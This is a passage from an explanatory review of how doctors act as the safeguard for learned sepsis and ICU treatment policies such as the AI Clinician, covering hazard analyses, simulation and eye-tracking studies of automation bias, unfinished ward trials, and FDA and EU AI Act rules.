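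Insulin dosing is also easier to test than ventilation or antibiotic treatment. Glucose responds within hours, staff measure it several times a day, and doctors agree on a safe range. Five days and 149 patients were therefore enough for a clear answer about glucose, though not about complications or survival. A trial of a ventilator policy that aims to prevent deaths would need far more patients and much longer follow-up.

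A literature search up to December 2026 found no published trial that randomised ICU patients to ventilator or antibiotic advice from an offline-learned policy.

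## Doctors as the safeguard: tests with safe and unsafe advice

Developers of learned treatment policies usually say that a doctor will make the final decision. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* argues that this makes decision support acceptable now, while a system that acts unsupervised would need stronger evidence. The argument assumes that doctors notice bad advice, have the time and information to judge it, and are not swayed by it. Most of the evidence on these assumptions comes from Imperial College London, where some of the AI Clinician's developers have tested how doctors respond to advice on fluids and vasopressors.

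### Defining a dangerous dose

Nobody knows the best dose of either treatment for a particular sepsis patient, so it is hard to say which advice is bad. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They then counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician chose the hazardous dose in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III.

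| Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | Data points with this condition | Doctors chose the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor, little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Adequate blood pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and high pressure in the central veins | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

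The AI Clinician chose the hazardous treatment less often than doctors in three of the four situations. In the third row of the table, the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, doctors made 21,489 of these choices and the AI Clinician made 20,079, about 7% fewer. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous treatment, which they set by trial and error. The new policy made 18,929 hazardous choices, 12% fewer than the doctors.

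That is a modest improvement for a system retrained specifically to avoid these treatments. One likely reason is that a policy based on clusters gives the same advice to every patient in a cluster, even if a few have much lower blood pressure than the rest. A fixed rule, like the guideline filter for ventilator settings, could block all the hazardous doses, but it would also block them for patients who need them.

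Some of the doctors' hazardous choices were probably deliberate. Doctors keep blood pressure unusually high after some brain haemorrhages, and they may leave low pressure untreated in dying patients. Festor and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also found that doctors left low pressure untreated more often in patients with lower SOFA scores, perhaps because those patients were well enough to tolerate it. The comparison may therefore make doctors look more careless than they were.

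The estimates suggesting that retraining reduced performance only slightly are not credible. Off-policy evaluation gave a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If survival still counted as +100 and death as −100, these values would mean that almost nobody would die under the original policy and about half would die under the doctors, but about four in five of the MIMIC-III patients in the original AI Clinician study survived.

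### Do doctors stop dangerous advice?

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 ICU doctors in a mock intensive care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw the advice on a screen and chose again. The doctor also said whether they would stop the advised doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

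The researchers invented all the advice. It was safe for four of the patients, but for the other two, following it would have meant a large overdose or underdose of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases where doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the advice. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, about 13 would have gone ahead if nobody else had checked them, and about six if every request for a senior opinion had led to a rejection.

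The conditions made dangerous advice easier to catch than it would be on a ward. Doctors had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. A third of the advice was unsafe, whereas a doctor who has seen 200 sensible recommendations in a row may well check the next one less carefully. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues accept may have raised the share that doctors stopped.

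If 20 of every 1,000 recommendations were dangerous and doctors on a ward did as well as those in the simulation, they would reject about 17 of the 20 dangerous recommendations and 284 of the 980 safe ones. About 94% of the advice they rejected would therefore be safe. Some of those rejections could still be reasonable, because advice classed as "safe" in the study was not necessarily the best advice. Among the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data, doctors' own first choices of fluid dose differed from the group average by a mean of 217 ml per hour.

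Smaller errors are harder to notice. Doctors in the AutoKinetics trial, for example, were unlikely to discover that its meropenem model risked underdosing, because they did not see measured concentrations of the drug.

### Time, information and explanations

In the simulation, junior doctors would have stopped 79% of the unsafe advice themselves, and would have either stopped it or asked for a second opinion in 94% of cases. The safeguard therefore depended partly on having someone to ask, which can be difficult at night.

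Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed a small group of doctors and nurses at three London hospitals. A first-year doctor said that, on a night shift, they would follow the AI Clinician only if its advice was sensible and agreed with their own view, and that they would still prefer a colleague's opinion. This is cautious, but the advice cannot improve treatment if the doctor follows it only when it matches their own plan.

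The interviewees discussed a real 45-year-old patient. Seven hours into treatment, her mean arterial pressure was 99 mmHg, well above the usual target of 65. The AI Clinician recommended cutting her vasopressor dose to about a third and giving her almost twice as much fluid. Reducing the vasopressor was easy to justify, but she was passing very little urine, and one nurse worried that more fluid would overload her. The nurse could not tell whether the system had learned that patients like her benefit from more fluid or had made a mistake.

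Explanations are supposed to help with this problem. The screen in the simulation showed four kinds alongside each recommendation:

- how much better the system rated the advised dose than the alternatives;
- the change in short-term mortality it predicted;
- the five measurements that most influenced the advice;
- the three past patients who most influenced its training.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 of the 38 doctors looked. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommended doses. Their eyes settled on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance, although the sample was too small to rule out a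 real one. The doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor noticeably more after unsafe advice.

This suggests that the doctors recognised an extreme dose from the dose itself. They could not catch a moderate error that way. An explanation may not help either, because it comes from the same model as the advice. If confounding has made a low dose look safer than it is, an explanation that gives the predicted change in mortality will contain the same error.

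Explanations may be more useful when a doctor can check them. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-rays, reports that verifiable explanations help readers check the image. A doctor treating sepsis can check that a patient's lactate is high, but cannot confirm from the chart that this patient should receive more vasopressor because of it.

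### Drawn towards the advice

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured how advice changes a prescription. They asked 86 ICU doctors to use a computer to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients each. Depending on the patient, doctors saw no advice, doses chosen by other doctors, a recommendation from the AI Clinician, or that recommendation with a list of the measurements that influenced it most. The table shows the average change in dose compared with doctors who saw no advice for the same patients.

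| Information shown | Fluid, ml per hour | Vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.87) | 0.04 (p = 0.20) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

Adding the explanation made no clear difference. The AI advice probably had a smaller effect than the table suggests, because the table counts both increases and decreases as positive changes. Ordinary differences between groups of doctors can therefore produce a large average, as probably happened with the 70 ml per hour in the first row. The results also do not prove that doctors trust software more than colleagues, because the two sources recommended different doses.

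The doctors did not seem enthusiastic about the technology. Trainees rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.6 out of 5 on average, and senior doctors at 2.2. But their attitude to AI and their experience had little relation to how closely they followed the advice, and their ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they followed it. A hospital therefore cannot rely on sceptical staff to resist bad advice, or on a satisfaction survey to find out whether explanations work.

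Advice may also fail to make treatment more consistent. Doctors' prescriptions varied less when the recommended dose was lower than their usual choice, but more when it was higher, perhaps because some followed the advice and others did not.

Doctors can reject advice and still be influenced by it. In the simulation, Festor and colleagues measured this with the formula

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

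Suppose a doctor plans to give 0.10 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute, the system advises 0.50, and the doctor settles on 0.18. The influence is 0.2, because the doctor moved a fifth of the way from the planned dose to the advised one. Although the doctor rejected the advice, the final dose is nearly double the planned one.

Unsafe advice did not influence doctors significantly more or less than safe advice. The average change in vasopressor dose was 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The difference is partly because the unsafe doses were much further from what doctors had planned. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which is some protection if a colleague is available. But the share of advice that doctors stop does not measure how far they moved their doses towards it.

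Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept unsafe advice. For one of the two unsafe recommendations each doctor saw, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had intended to reject the advice then accepted it. The study included only 38 doctors, so it gives little idea of how often such pressure would work.

Over-reliance may be much worse in other settings. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of skin problems in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice. A wrong diagnosis may be harder to recognise than an extreme dose of a drug that ICU doctors use every day.

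### The AI Clinician on the ward

The Imperial team planned to move from simulation to real patients in two stages. The first, XP1 (NCT05287477), was a silent study at two London hospital trusts, with a target of 15 participants. As in IntelliLung's study, the staff treating the patients would not see the advice. Off-duty doctors would review the patients' data, choose doses, see the advice and choose again. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* records a favourable ethics opinion dated 25 January 2022.

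According to Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, these doctors would also rate each recommended dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". These ratings are more informative than simple agreement because they separate doses a doctor would not choose from doses the doctor considers wrong. The study would also measure how often essential data were missing and how long the system took to respond.

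The second stage was planned as a bedside study of 64 participants in four ICUs. In Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* (NCT05748301), doctors would see live advice for their own patients and record whether it seemed appropriate, whether it changed their prescription and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose. The study was due to run from February to June 2023, but Imperial last updated the registration on 28 February 2023, and a copy from June 2026 lists the study's status as unknown.

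Literature searches up to December 2026 found no published results from either study, so the published evidence on how doctors respond to the AI Clinician still comes from simulations, computer cases and interviews. The XP2 registration describes XP1 as already carried out, but a registry copy of XP1 still lists it as recruiting, so it is unclear how many patients either study enrolled. Hospital studies can stall for many reasons, so the missing results do not show that the system failed.

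Software needs testing on wards because it can cause harm even when doctors make every decision. In their 2022 safety analysis, Festor and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which alerts for acute kidney injury may have caused harm in some settings.

### Why useful advice is hard to check

*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) describes the central difficulty. Advice has to be close enough to ordinary practice for a doctor to consider it safe, but different enough to improve treatment. Advice that matches the doctor's plan changes nothing, and the doctor has to judge any other advice using the same knowledge and experience that it is meant to improve on.

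*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* proposes a test for a ventilator assistant called AVA, but the test addresses only half of this problem. Clinicians would try to tell AVA's recommendations from treatment that doctors gave, and if they could not, the researchers would treat that as a sign of safety. This could catch bizarre advice, but a system that copied average practice would pass without improving anyone's care, and one that had found a better treatment might fail.

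An invented example shows how much patient outcomes depend on the doctor's judgement. A system disagrees with doctors 200 times, and following its advice would either help or harm a patient by the same amount each time. The table shows the number of patients helped minus the number harmed, depending on how doctors respond.

| How doctors respond | 120 recommendations good, 80 bad | 80 good, 120 bad |
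|---|---|---|
| Follow all of them | +40 | −40 |
| Follow 71% of the good and 17% of the bad | +72 | +36 |
| Follow 40% of each | +16 | −16 |

The second row uses the simulation's rates and assumes that doctors follow any advice they would not stop. If doctors could tell good advice from bad this well, even a system that gave mostly bad advice would be useful. But the bad advice in the simulation was extreme. When the choice is between two ordinary doses, doctors may do little better than in the third row, and the result then depends almost entirely on how good the system is.

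A doctor may know about a severe penicillin allergy or brain haemorrhage that is missing from the system's data, and can then reject the advice for a clear reason. An error caused by confounding is much harder to detect. Suppose a policy slightly underdoses every severely ill patient because patients on low doses in the old records were healthier. Each recommendation looks reasonable, and some patients would die under either dose. No single case reveals the mistake, so giving a doctor the final decision does not solve the problem.

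Doctors may also want advice most when it is hardest to check. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians were sceptical of AI advice on simple decisions, such as the first fluids in an uncomplicated case, but more open to it on continuing fluid treatment and choosing a vasopressor. The group is far too small to establish a pattern, but the preference is understandable because doctors need little help with decisions they already find easy.

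### Showing doubt, offering choices and staying silent

Doctors in the 2023 experiment saw only a pair of exact doses. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors might be more likely to follow advice if the system also showed how certain it was. That would help only if the certainty were justified. If the estimates do not account for hidden confounders, as T4's did not, a narrow range could make a doctor more willing to accept bad advice.

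The system could also show several options when their estimated values are close. If the estimated values of four doses are 71.0, 70.8, 70.5 and 60.0, recommending only the first exaggerates a tiny difference. If the system showed the first three, the doctor would see that the choice among them matters little according to the model, and could choose for reasons missing from the data. However, a large confounding error could still put the best dose in fourth place.

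A list also may not prevent over-reliance if one option stands out. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians choosing antidepressants saw one highlighted recommendation, which was sometimes a deliberately poor choice, and a list of the top five. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the explanations did not protect clinicians from the bad recommendations.

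*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes a sepsis interface that shows how often doctors gave each treatment to similar patients and points out when they were inconsistent. It does not directly recommend a treatment or show how the patients fared. The interface does not present the most common treatment as the best, but a doctor may still read it that way. Common treatments can be harmful, as were the large breaths in older ventilator records.

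Withholding advice when there are too few similar patients is a sensible safeguard, but a strict threshold would leave many unusual patients without advice, and a loose one would allow advice based on very little evidence. If 30% of 50 similar patients died on a particular dose, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 900 patients. When the system withholds advice, the screen should show the reason, or a doctor may assume that the current treatment is fine.

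Hospitals could also record every time a doctor overrides the advice, with the reason. If doctors repeatedly reject low blood-pressure targets for patients with brain haemorrhages, developers learn that the system needs that diagnosis as an input. But the override rate alone is hard to interpret, because a low rate can mean that the advice is good or that doctors have stopped checking it. Comparing how patients fared after accepted and rejected advice would not show which is true, because it would be open to the same confounding as the VentPilot comparison.

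*Precision medicine in sepsis*, a review from November 2026, proposes that AI show doctors where its assessment differs from theirs, and that any treatment recommendation be tested in randomised comparisons. Doctors could make those differences visible by recording their own plan before they see the advice. Doctors in the simulation did this, and the advice still influenced their doses, so recording a plan first is not enough protection. A randomised trial could detect a small harmful effect across many patients, even if no doctor could see it in a single patient.

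### American and European rules

American law gives considerable weight to a doctor's ability to check advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, decision-support software does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that fails any condition can come under the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules, which may require clearance or approval before sale.

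FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance that gives the agency's current interpretation. The agency issued it on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January. Under this guidance, repeated or continuous measurements from a monitoring device count as a pattern, and software that analyses such patterns remains a device. A ventilator adviser that reads continuous data, as IntelliLung does, would therefore probably count as a device in the United States.

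Urgency is another obstacle to the exemption, because the FDA holds that a doctor may be unable to review advice independently when a decision is time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not define "time-critical". Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists software whose advice needs a response within 24 hours as an example of software that remains a device. Hourly ventilator or vasopressor advice would fit that description. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

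Cooley criticises the agency for citing only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute to support its concern about over-reliance. The Imperial experiments are more relevant. They partly support the concern, because advice changed ICU doctors' doses even without time pressure, but the doctors also stopped most of the extreme recommendations.

The FDA may regulate antibiotic advice less strictly. The guidance gives the example of software that suggests a specific approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. In the 2022 version, the FDA had expected software to offer more than one option. OptAB probably would not benefit from this policy. It forecasts how a patient will respond to each drug, and Cooley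 lists software that predicts a patient's response to treatment as a device.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of the risk of over-reliance, and override or stop them. *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes medical AI as high-risk under the Act.

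That duty does not yet apply. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. ITCKO's *EU AI Omnibus* lists medical devices among these products and gives the previous date as 2 August 2027.

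When the duty does apply, an override button will be the easiest part to provide. A doctor who notices an extreme dose in time can use the button to protect the patient, but has no reason to press it when wrong advice looks like ordinary care.
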